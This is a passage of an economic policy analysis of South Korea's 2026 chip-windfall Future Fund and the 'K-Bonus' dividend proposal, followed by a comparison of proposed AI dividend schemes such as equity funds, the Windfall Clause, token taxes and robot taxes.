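The 2027 budget does little to restrain spending. At 825 trillion won, it is 13.3% larger than the original 2026 budget, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026). The government plans for annual spending to pass 1,000 trillion won by 2030, by which time the Budget Office expects windfall revenue to have stopped. 이 (2026) reported in *‘관리재정수지’ 적자 줄었지만… 2028년부터 다시 악화* that the deficit, excluding the social security funds' surplus, would fall below 1% of GDP in 2027 but widen again from 2028.

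The government and the Democratic Party reject warnings that the fund could run out in four or five years. Financial News (2026) reported that they intend to keep spending freely for one or two years and then slow the growth in spending. Any government would find that harder to do than to promise, and because Lee's term ends in 2030, his successor could have to do much of it.

김 compares the reserve with the last slump, when tax receipts for 2023 and 2024 together were 87.2 trillion won below forecast. The 129.2 trillion now planned would cover such a shortfall about one and a half times. But if the projects continued at 39 trillion a year, covering both them and the shortfall for two years would require 165 trillion, 36 trillion more than the reserve. Tax revenue is also much larger now, so errors of the same percentage, measured against the 2027 forecast, would come to about 131 trillion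 won and use up the whole reserve before the projects received anything. Any windfall revenue in 2028 would help, but the government might spend that as well.

In *Korea Should Turn Its Chip Windfall Into Lasting Productive Capacity* (2026), published in July, Sejin Kim of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, set three conditions for success. The law should define windfall revenue by a transparent multi-year baseline, limit annual withdrawals and reduce commitments when chip revenue returns to normal. The ten-year benchmark partly meets the first condition, as long as the ministry does not keep changing the starting level. The December agreement seems to contain neither an annual limit on withdrawals nor a rule for reducing commitments.

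Ireland, where three corporate groups paid 46% of corporate tax in 2024, faced a similar problem and created two funds. The Future Ireland Fund is due to receive 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035, holds mostly shares and cannot pay anything out before 2041. A smaller fund for infrastructure and climate projects holds cash and safe bonds that the government can use in a downturn. South Korea has one fund for long-term saving, support in a downturn and its new projects. Its managers may buy shares as well as bonds. Shares could fall in the same slump as tax receipts, while cash and short-term bonds would earn little for future generations.

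### Which of Kim's aims the fund meets

Kim's main complaint in May was that the government had spent the proceeds of the 2021 and 2022 boom without principles agreed beforehand. The Future Fund addresses the part of this complaint about saving. A formula roughly determines how much the government must set aside before ministries can ask for the money. Because the fund uses windfall revenue, it avoids the flaw in Kim's original idea, which would have produced less money as forecasts improved. It is also consistent with Kim's promise to companies, since it uses only taxes they already owe.

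The government has named four broad spending areas and kept wide discretion within them. That is more of a principle than it had in 2022, but far weaker than Norway's limit on withdrawals. Of the five uses on Kim's list, the plan clearly includes two, help for young people and the rural basic income. It gives adult learning a smaller place, through institutions rather than the personal education accounts Kim suggested. Higher pensions and support for artists are not among the main areas. Leaving out pensions is sensible because the fund may have no new windfall revenue after 2028.

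The Future Fund gives no citizen a claim to a share of the boom's gains, so the government has dropped the idea that gave the people's dividend its name. A 45-year-old office worker in Seoul with no children will receive no payment from the fund in 2027, and will benefit mainly if the AI projects raise growth or the reserve prevents a tax increase in the next slump.

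## The "K-Bonus" cash proposal

On 30 November, two days before parliament approved the Future Fund, ruling party leader Kim Min-seok suggested giving some of the chip money directly to the public. He wrote on X and Facebook that, with real incomes falling and domestic demand weak, it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a people's dividend or a "K-Bonus".

Kim Min-seok and Kim Yong-beom are different people. Kim Yong-beom, who wrote the May post, was a presidential aide and had left office three months earlier. Kim Min-seok is a career politician who was prime minister in June and now leads the Democratic Party. In a 2 December editorial, Segye Ilbo treated his suggestion as a second attempt at the same idea and accused the party of a chronic addiction to public spending.

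### What Kim Min-seok proposed

Kim Min-seok started his proposal from a Bank of Korea estimate of who gains from the chip boom. The bank expects chips to generate 576 trillion won of extra value added in 2026, with 328 trillion going to companies, 177 trillion to the government and 41 trillion to households, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체로 번 돈, 국민배당"…김민석, 'K-보너스' 제안(종합)*. Households would therefore receive about 7%.

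That share will probably rise in 2027, when Samsung and SK hynix pay most of the bonuses on this year's profits. If profits match the forecasts, those bonuses will total about 67 trillion won, more than households' entire share for 2026. But they will go to only about 110,000 chip employees, so they will hardly address the complaint that most people get little from the boom.

The K-Bonus took up one sentence of the post. *김민석 “반도체 초과세수로 국민배당·K-보너스 활용 검토할 때* (윤, 2026) reported that Kim Min-seok also wanted companies to reinvest and the government to spend on living standards and future industries such as robots and energy. He did not say how much the bonus would be, who would get it or when. He had raised a related idea before, telling parliament in September that he had proposed considering a basic income paid from the returns of advanced industry.

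On 1 December he backed away from the proposal, saying the K-Bonus was only an idea, according to 이데일리's *김민석 "K보너스, 아이디어 차원"…野 "국민경제 망치는 길* (2026). He added on the party's YouTube channel that he had not settled on cash or any other method. He defended the word "dividend" by pointing to the public's contribution to the chip industry, as Kim Yong-beom had in May.

This defence fits badly with the condition in his post. If citizens deserve a return because they helped to build the industry, they deserve it even when household spending is strong. If the aim is to support spending in a weak economy, past contributions don't matter, and the government should give the money to people who will spend it. The condition also makes the K-Bonus hard to plan for, because tax receipts usually fall short of forecasts when the economy is weak. Weak household spending and a large tax surplus occurred together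 in 2026 only because the boom was narrow.

### Household income, shops and jobs

The economic figures in late 2026 gave Kim Min-seok a reasonable case for acting. Kim Bo-kyoung reported them in the Korea Times, except for the growth forecast, which comes from a News1 article in Financial News.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Household income, third quarter, compared with a year earlier | +0.8% |
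| The same after inflation | −2.1% |
| Retail sales, October, compared with September | −4.2%, the largest fall since July 2020 |
| Number of people in work, October, compared with a year earlier | +139,000 (average in 2025: +193,000) |
| Youth employment | 49 months of decline in a row |
| Bank of Korea's growth forecast for 2026 | 3.9% |

Kim Jin-sung, a researcher at Heungkuk Life Insurance, told News1 that the boom came mainly from higher prices, so it had done little for production, jobs or incomes elsewhere. Chipmakers do not need more workers to sell the same number of chips at a higher price.

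The fall in real income is less alarming, however, because the comparison is with a quarter in which the government handed out consumption coupons. The two rounds in 2025 came to about 261,000 won per person. For a couple with an income of 5 million won a month in that quarter, coupons included, the coupons were worth about 174,000 won a month, or 3.5% of their income. If their income was 0.8% higher a year later, at 5.04 million won, it had risen 4.4% excluding the coupons, which is more than prices rose. Some people received the second coupon only in October, but the real decline would disappear in this example even if only two thirds of the money fell in the third quarter.

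Losing the coupons did leave households with less to spend, but much of the 2.1% fall probably reflects the end of a one-time payment, not a drop in wages. A K-Bonus would likewise raise incomes in the quarter when people received it and make them appear to fall in the same quarter of the next year.

The retail figure covers a single month and may partly reflect the autumn holiday in late September, which could have brought some shopping forward. The decline in the youth figure is the most persistent, but it began in 2022, well before this boom, and the number of young people is also shrinking. Jang Dong-hyuk, the People Power Party leader, wrote that people need "jobs", not a "dividend". He is right that a bonus would not get a graduate hired, but that alone is not a reason to deny help to people with weak incomes.

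### Why the government needs a supplementary budget

Kwon Chil-seung, the Democratic Party's policy chief, said on 1 December that Kim Min-seok was concerned the boom's gains were not trickling down. Two days later Kwon hinted at a supplementary budget and said the government had discretion over "about 20 percent of the fund". Some analysts took this to mean the government could pay everyone about 150,000 won without asking parliament.

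Rhie Sang-min, a senior research fellow at the Fiscal Reform Institute, rejected that interpretation. The 20% rule covers only programmes already in the Future Fund's plan. If the plan gives a youth programme 1 trillion won, the government can raise that to 1.2 trillion. The plan contains no K-Bonus, so the government has nothing to increase. The 20% is also a share of planned spending, not of the whole fund, so it comes to 7.8 trillion won rather than 40 trillion.

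The reserve of about 129 trillion won is a more plausible source. Rhie said the government could move this money into the general budget but would still need parliament's approval to spend it on a new payment. It was also too late to add the K-Bonus to the 2027 budget, which parliament was about to pass. *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* (이, 2026) therefore described a supplementary budget in early 2027, funded from the reserve, as the option that was possible in theory.

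The Democratic Party has enough seats to pass a supplementary budget, but under the constitution only the government can submit one. The government would also find it awkward to cite one of the legal grounds for such a budget while the central bank forecasts 4.1% growth for 2027, though the law did not prevent one in April 2026.

### What each person would get

The possible payments range from a small amount to almost two months' pay. The table shows each sum divided equally among 51.7 million people and compared with the 2027 minimum wage of 10,700 won an hour.

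| Source of the money | Total (trillion won) | Per person (won) | Hours of work at the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the fund's planned spending | 7.8 | 151,000, once | 14 |
| Excess tax revenue of 2026 going into the fund | 39.2 | 758,000, once | 71 |
| The whole fund | 201.5 | 3,900,000, once | 364 |
| 3% of the whole fund | 6.0 | 117,000 a year | 11 |

At early December exchange rates, these payments are worth roughly $115, $575, $2,950 and $90.

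The first would give a family of four about 600,000 won. That would help with a month's groceries, but residents of the rural basic income counties receive the same amount every month. The payment would also do little for shopkeepers. At the rates KDI researchers found for the 2020 relief payment, 7.8 trillion won would add only 2.0 to 2.8 trillion won in new sales. Cash could add less, because people can save it or spend it anywhere.

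A poor household could use a payment of 758,000 won to clear a credit card debt or pay several months of heating bills. But parliament has already assigned this money to the Future Fund, so a K-Bonus of this size would leave the fund with 162.3 trillion won.

Paying out the whole fund would give a family of four about 15.6 million won, enough to pay off a car loan or cover much of a year's rent in a cheap area. It would also cancel every project in the fund and leave no reserve for the next chip slump. Because most of the tax has yet to come in, the government would have to borrow to pay early in 2027.

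The yearly payment would follow Norway's rule for withdrawals and could continue after the boom, but 117,000 won a year is less than 10,000 won a month. Even that figure is too high, because the government plans to spend part of the fund in 2027. A payment of 3% of the 129.2 trillion won reserve would be only about 75,000 won a year. In August, an official in the presidential office said the fund was not permanent and would finance projects over three or four years, iNews24 reported.

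### Inflation and interest rates

The Bank of Korea has raised its main interest rate three times in 2026, to 3.25%. Annual consumer price inflation slowed to 2.7% in November, but core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices, rose to 2.9%. Kim Jung-sik, an emeritus professor of economics at Yonsei University, told News1 that expanding the budget while the central bank tightens would have serious side effects. Kang Sung-jin of Korea University expected prices to rise immediately and thought the bank might have to raise rates again.

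A rise in interest rates could cost a family more than the bonus. A family of four would get 600,000 won from the smallest K-Bonus, but a rise of a quarter of a percentage point would add 750,000 won a year in interest on a variable-rate mortgage of 300 million won.

Whether the K-Bonus would cause such an increase depends on its size. A payment of 7.8 trillion won is about 0.3% of a year's GDP, and people would save part of it or use it for things they would have bought anyway. The Bank of Korea would be very unlikely to raise rates for that alone. Paying out 201.5 trillion won, almost 7% of GDP, would be reckless in an economy already growing faster than the bank thinks it can sustain.

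On 2 December, Park Choong-kwon, a People Power Party spokesman, accused the ruling party of "injecting money into the economy" while the bank was tightening. That same day, his own party agreed to a 2027 budget about 97 trillion won larger than the original 2026 budget. If he is worried about inflation, that increase should worry him far more than a 7.8 trillion won bonus. In September, according to Financial News, the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, denied that the planned budget was out of step with monetary policy, so he could hardly claim that a much smaller payment would be.

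### Debt, targeting and votes

Many economists would rather use the money to reduce debt. On 26 November, four days before Kim Min-seok's post, 50 current and former presidents and members of ten economics and public finance societies urged the government not to increase the national debt in a year when tax revenue rises sharply. They argued that a country can borrow in hard times because it repaid its debts in ordinary ones.

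Park Choong-kwon called the K-Bonus "a bill sent to future generations". The smallest version would impose a modest burden. At 3% interest, leaving 7.8 trillion won of debt unpaid costs 234 billion won a year, or about 4,500 won per person. The objection is much stronger if the payment is repeated regularly.

The K-Bonus would also draw on money that ministries were already competing for. In October the government cut that month's bond issue by 5 trillion won. The finance ministry reportedly wanted to cut borrowing by about 10 trillion won, while the budget ministry was more cautious because it wanted to put money into the Future Fund. NewsTomato reported that the presidential office said the ministries had settled their early differences.

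Kang's other objection, that most people do not need the money, is harder to answer. He said that the self-employed and the young were struggling, rather than the whole economy as in the pandemic, and asked why the government would not simply help those groups. The same 7.8 trillion won would give 10 million people 780,000 won each. Supporters can reply that a dividend is a share, not welfare, and so should not depend on need, but this reply is weaker because Kim Min-seok made falling incomes a condition of the payment. News1 found that economists generally agreed with Kim's aim of getting more of the boom's gains to households but disagreed about the method.

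The People Power Party also says the K-Bonus is meant to buy votes. Jang wrote that the Democratic Party wanted to scatter money because its approval ratings had collapsed, and others in his party pointed to the next general election. Kim Min-seok denied this. The election is not due until April 2028, so a single payment in early 2027 would be an inefficient way to win it, but falling ratings may well have influenced when Kim raised the idea. Yoon Sang-hyun, another People Power Party lawmaker, called the bonus "semiconductor populism" that relied on a temporary rise in tax revenue (송, 2026, *윤상현 "K-보너스는 반도체 포퓰리즘…초과세수는 미래 성장 기반에 써야*). This is a good argument against an annual bonus but a weaker one against a single payment, since temporary revenue can safely cover a temporary expense.

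### The government's answer

On 9 December Park Hong-keun told MBC radio that the government had not reviewed a people's dividend and would concentrate on carrying out the 2027 budget's spending on living standards, 이데일리 reported. Newspim reported that he also answered criticism that the Future Fund favours growth over people's immediate needs, saying that reducing inequality was one of its main aims. The presidential office and the finance ministry do not appear to have responded separately.

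Park's statement matters because his ministry would have to draft any supplementary budget. He did not rule out a later one. If the chip companies' tax payments in March 2027 exceed the forecast, the government will again have unallocated excess tax revenue.

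## Proposals elsewhere to make AI companies pay a dividend

Foreign commentators mostly treated Kim Yong-beom's post as an early case of a problem that other rich countries would soon face. People in the United States and Britain had for years been proposing ways to share the gains from AI. Most of their plans would take more from companies than Kim's would, and most target AI model developers rather than chipmakers.

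### Foreign reactions to Kim's post

Semafor noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had already suggested some form of basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. None of the four appears to have commented on Kim's proposal.

The fullest defence came from Catherine Thorbecke (2026), whose Bloomberg column, *AI Backlash Will Cost More Than a Dividend*, argued that a dividend would cost little compared with the political anger that mass job losses could cause. The row broke out even though only 16% of South Koreans told the pollster Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans. But Thorbecke did not think cash payments were enough, according to the full text in the Taipei Times (2026), because they can push up prices and do nothing for people who want useful work. Thorbecke wanted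 companies that use AI to justify layoffs to disclose where and why they cut jobs, so that governments can direct help to the people affected.

Thorbecke accepted that oil is different from a private technology company, but argued that model developers have also used a common resource, the writing and pictures of billions of people, often without permission or payment. This argument hardly applies to memory makers such as Samsung and SK hynix. Kim's argument for those companies relied on the country's industrial base instead.

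Douglas Kim (2026) was hostile to the idea in *"National Dividend" For Excess Profits from Korean AI/Semiconductor Companies?*, which was written for investors and has "Karl Marx Would Be Proud" added to its title. Kim thought a dividend highly unlikely within one or two years but possible in five to ten if AI reaches human-level general ability. The short-term forecast has held up so far.

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said in May, at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, that nobody knew how to share the value created by AI with all of society. He was not talking about South Korea, but The Asia Business Daily's *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?* cited his remark in calling for a public debate on both excess profits and tax revenue.

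### Taxes that companies pay in shares

Altman's March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an "American Equity Fund" that would make an annual payment in money and shares to every adult citizen. Every year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion. A 2.5% tax on all of them would have raised $1.25 trillion a year, or $5,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman expected the two taxes together to yield about $13,500 a year per adult after a decade of growth.

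This tax would cover every large company, so nobody would have to decide which ones are AI companies. A company with no profit could still pay it by issuing new shares. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, since each of their shares would then represent a smaller part of the company. Someone who owned 10% at the start would own about 7.8% after ten years.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give a public fund 50% of each AI company with annual sales above $200 million through a one-time tax paid in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). At Altman's rate, a fund that kept all its shares would need about 27 years to own that much. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI business from the rest. Sanders stressed that the tax was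 not on profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promises a first dividend of more than $1,000 a person in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. But the fund is not allowed to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. The other shareholders would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders admitted to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable. If the companies paid out 1% of their value, which is closer to what large US companies normally pay, each person would get about $206.

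The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fall. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, and the dividend would shrink too.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares, and Sanders wants it to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* focuses on how much power this would give a few appointees. The commission's duties also conflict, because a company that keeps workers it could replace will usually earn less and pay smaller dividends. Sanders may well think saving jobs is worth the smaller dividends, but the promise of $1,000 doesn't account for the reduction.

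Roll Call called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

President Trump has also shown interest in a public stake. In June he said he would soon meet AI companies to discuss it, and predicted that "the public will become very rich", according to Fortune (2026). He gave no terms. Ethan Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns 10% of a company has a reason to rescue it. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, though a later Congress could find the money elsewhere.

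### Funds and accounts proposed by AI companies

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* welcomed the plan, arguing that if machines do more of the work, most of the income will go to whoever owns them.

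Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treated the paper as advertising by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. That may be right, but a company can propose a good idea for selfish reasons. OpenAI's support would be easier to judge if the company accepted a specific contribution, but its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

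Anthropic prefers individual accounts. In its June 2026 economic policy framework, it proposed extending the US government's new investment accounts for children to young adults, then to workers in jobs that AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults (Anthropic, 2026). AI companies could put shares into the accounts, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow slowly. They would be little use to someone who loses a job in 2029, because at 5% a year $1,000 becomes only about $1,160 in three years, compared with about $4,300 in 30.

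In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne called in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth. Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy had earlier proposed an "AI Bond" to finance the industry and spread the returns across the country, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). A tax paid in shares would take a stake in AI companies from their existing owners, so the state would not have to risk public money buying one. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Polcz and Bearer-Friend consider a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner.

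### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a voluntary alternative in 2020. Under their Windfall Clause, an AI company signs a binding promise to give away part of its future profits if those profits become very large compared with the world economy. The share rises with profits in brackets, like an income tax. Because the company signs before it knows whether it will earn that much, the promise costs it little at the time and may earn it goodwill with governments and staff.

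Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and the brackets are those in the table. Samsung's forecast operating profit for 2026 is about $288 billion at early December exchange rates. The clause was meant for AI developers, but Samsung shows how the brackets would apply to one of the world's most profitable companies. The last column shows an imaginary AI company that makes $3 trillion.

| Part of annual profit | Share given away | Samsung | Imaginary AI company |
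|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% | $1.7 billion | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion (10%) | 20% | 0 | $360 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | $1.7 billion | $370.8 billion |

Divided among 8.2 billion people, Samsung's payment comes to about 20 cents each and the imaginary company's to about $45. Samsung's profit is equivalent to more than a tenth of South Korea's GDP but only about 0.24% of the world's. A pledge with these brackets is meant for a future in which one company earns more than most nations, so it would do almost nothing for a country in the middle of a chip boom.

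No leading AI developer appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised any profit beyond the caps to its non-profit parent. In its 2025 restructuring it dropped the caps and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The non-profit may end up richer this way, but OpenAI changed the promise before it cost investors anything. A contract clause would be harder to change, provided that someone had the right and the money to sue.

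### Token taxes and robot taxes

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Developers charge business customers by the token. In May 2025, Amodei suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. He acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest.

His company, Anthropic, has since been more cautious about the details. In October 2025 it wrote that taxes on tokens or computing power deserved serious study. The June 2026 framework listed levies on tokens, computing or revenue as possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, but Anthropic was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei wrote more generally of paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant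 companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how a token tax might work. At a rate of 10%, a developer that charges $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. The company that runs the data centre counts the tokens and reports the tax, because a developer could otherwise understate its sales. If the company cannot verify the count from outside the model, it applies a standard rate based on average use. If that fails too, it carries out an audit with access to the model's inner workings.

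Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows three versions of the tax applied to that sum, with all the money going to Americans. This is a generous assumption because many of the customers live elsewhere.

| Tax | Raised in a quarter | Per American in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of all revenue | $510 million | $6 |
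| 10% of all revenue | $1.7 billion | $20 |
| 10% of sales to consumers, if they are a fifth of revenue | $340 million | $4 |

The last row matters because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Economists have a good reason to exempt business purchases, because otherwise products that go through more companies carry more tax. For example, a software company that pays tax on the AI it uses passes the tax on to a bank that buys its software, and the bank passes it on to its customers.

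But this exemption undermines another of the paper's arguments, that the token tax is a kind of robot tax, which should stop companies from choosing AI over people merely because governments tax wages more heavily. A bank that replaces 100 clerks with AI agents would pay no token tax, because it is a business customer. The government cannot both tax the bank's tokens to protect the clerks and exempt those tokens to keep production efficient.

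Token counts also vary by language. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 30 in Korean, the Korean user pays 50% more in both price and tax. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates to correct for this. They have not settled how to tax companies that run a freely available model on their own computers, since there is no sale to tax.

Bill Gates proposed the best-known robot tax in 2017. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the government collects $15,000 in income and payroll taxes. The company replaces the worker with software that costs $20,000, so its profit rises by $30,000. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, it pays an extra $6,300, and the government loses $8,700. Gates wanted a tax on the robot to make up the difference and pay for more people to teach and to care for the elderly. Deciding what counts as a robot is difficult. Spreadsheets also replaced clerks, and many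 companies automate by not hiring instead of dismissing anyone. South Korea's government took an easier route in 2017 when it proposed reducing a tax credit for investment in automation, which some newspapers called the world's first robot tax.

| Design | Who pays | Base and rate | Who benefits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's equity fund, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | 2.5% a year of market value and land value | Every adult citizen | An essay; no government has adopted it |
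| Windfall Clause, 2020 | AI developers that sign | A rising share of very large profits | Humanity in general | No leading developer appears to have signed |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | AI companies with sales above $200 million | Half of their shares, once | Everyone in the US, through cash and services | Not passed |
| OpenAI's wealth fund, 2026 | Partly AI companies | Contributions to a fund | Every citizen | Company proposal |
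| Token tax | AI developers, or users through higher prices | 3% (Amodei) or 10% (Irwin and colleagues' example) | The government, for redistribution | Under study |
| Gates's robot tax, 2017 | Companies that automate | Roughly the tax the worker paid | People in teaching and care | Not adopted |

### Where the profit sits

These taxes would fall on very different companies, because AI developers have large sales but small or negative profits, while their suppliers make large profits. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and most other companies that only build models as "hugely unprofitable" and reported that Anthropic expected to break even by the end of 2028. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but expensive computing contracts caused an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

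| Third quarter of 2026 | SK hynix | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $78 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating profit | $62 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Tax at 25% of operating profit | $15.6 billion | 0 |
| Tax at 3% of revenue | $2.4 billion | $0.5 billion |

A profits tax would collect nothing from Anthropic in such a quarter. A 3% revenue tax would nearly double its loss if it could not raise prices. The same tax would be a minor expense for SK hynix. Some developers are also very profitable because of their other businesses. Google, for example, can pay for its models from advertising, so a profits tax would apply to it but would not separate its AI profit from the rest.

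The value of an equity tax depends on what investors expect a company to earn later. If they value a loss-making developer at $1 trillion, half of its shares are worth $500 billion on the day the tax is due. The public would then share the risk that those future profits never arrive. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a personal blog, objects that Silicon Valley companies differ greatly from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds. Norway could sell its oil from the start, while a fund that may not sell its AI shares can spend only the dividends.

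The choice of tax also determines which country gets the money. South Korea benefits from a profits tax because its companies make the memory chips that are in short supply. The United States would gain most from an equity tax, since most leading developers are American. A tax on use raises money wherever people use AI.

### What a country without chipmakers could tax

Most countries have neither a large chipmaker nor a leading AI developer, but they can still tax their residents' use of AI, and many already do through value-added tax (VAT). According to Anthropic's 2025 review, every member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has a VAT except the United States. South Korea has charged 10% VAT on digital services that foreign companies sell to consumers since 2015. In countries that already tax AI use through VAT, a token tax on consumers would mostly be a higher VAT rate on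 AI.

A tax on chatbot subscriptions would not pay for much of a dividend. If 10 million people in a country of 50 million subscribe to a chatbot at $20 a month, they spend $2.4 billion a year. A 10% tax raises $240 million, or $4.80 per person. If the developer passes on the whole tax, subscribers pay $24 a year more and get $4.80 back. The tax then moves money from subscribers to everyone else, which is not what supporters of an AI dividend intend.

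A country could also claim part of the developer's profit. The tax expert David Gamage wants governments to divide a multinational's worldwide profit according to where its customers are, so that the company cannot hide the profit in a tax haven. If a developer earned $40 billion and made 2% of its sales in the country, the government could tax $800 million of the profit, collecting $200 million at a 25% rate. The government would collect nothing in a year when the developer made a loss.

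The AI superpowers may veto a token tax, an objection that Irwin and colleagues list among the main ones. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A tax that treats foreign and domestic AI companies alike, as VAT does, is easier to defend than one aimed at a few American firms.

The country might do better to tax the local companies that profit from using AI. If an insurer uses foreign software to halve its office costs, much of the gain becomes its own profit, which is already taxed under the ordinary corporate tax. Competition may then lead the insurer to pass the gain on to customers.

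A government with savings can buy shares in foreign AI companies without imposing a new tax or provoking a dispute, an option that a poor country with heavy debts lacks. Singapore spends up to half of the returns on its state investments, which covers as much as 20% of its budget, according to The Asia Business Daily.

### What AI companies might owe the public

Sanders calls AI the product of humanity's "collective knowledge", much as Thorbecke did in defending Kim. The argument has some merit, since a language model could not exist without the text it learned from. But if contributing text entitles people to a payment, a South Korean novelist has a better claim than an American baby, and Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

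Identifiable authors can also seek payment directly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement does not establish a general right to payment for training. Paying authors individually also would not work well for billions of forum posts worth a fraction of a cent each. If companies owe something for those posts, an equal payment to everyone is a sensible way to pay it.

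Sanders also bases his proposal on decades of publicly funded research, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. Governments paid for this research and published it partly so that companies would use it, and drug makers and internet companies benefited in the same way. This is a good argument for making all of them pay corporate tax, but it does not explain why AI companies should pay more than the others.

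Job losses would give people a stronger claim, but it is too early to say how large they will be. Anthropic cites US evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Irwin and colleagues describe a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as showing a 16% rise in unemployment, but it measured a relative fall in employment. Some of the young people affected may not be unemployed, because they found other work or went back to university.

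Even large job losses would not by themselves justify an equal dividend. A payment of $1,000 does little for a translator who has lost a $50,000 salary, and a surgeon who still has a job doesn't need it. Anthropic's plan for unemployment of around 10% relies on longer unemployment insurance and help with retraining. Equal payments make more sense if so many people lose work that singling them out becomes pointless.

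Economists have a different reason to tax monopoly rents, meaning profit beyond what a company needs to stay in business. If a developer would build a model for a profit of 100 but earns 300, it would still build the model if the government took 150. However, a rent can be hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

Suppose ten companies each invest 100 and only one succeeds, receiving 1,500. Each company can expect to receive 150 on average, so investing makes sense. The winner's profit is 1,400. If the government treats 100 of that as normal and takes half of the rest, it collects 650 and leaves the winner with 850. The winner still makes a large profit, but companies that anticipated the tax would expect only 85 on average for the 100 they invest, so none of them should invest. A government could avoid this by also refunding part of the losers' losses, though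 voters might object to giving money to failed AI companies.

### Would ordinary taxes be enough?

South Korea's corporate tax receipts jumped in 2026 without any special levy on AI, which supports the argument that ordinary taxes are enough. The argument is less convincing where companies replace workers with AI, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose model Irwin and colleagues summarise, calculated the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

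maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much people reduce their taxable work when the tax on it rises. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46% of GDP. Reaching it would require a 77% tax on wages, which no country would impose. If AI raises α to 0.8, the maximum falls to 18%, and at 0.95 it is below 5%, so no tax on wages could fund a modern state.

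Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people still do most of it, and a token tax on end users is one way to do that. If AI systems later used much of the economy's output to build more AI, governments would have to tax computing power or other AI capital. This would slow investment, but there might be little else to tax. Irwin and colleagues consider only the earlier stage, because the later one appears only in the most extreme forecasts.

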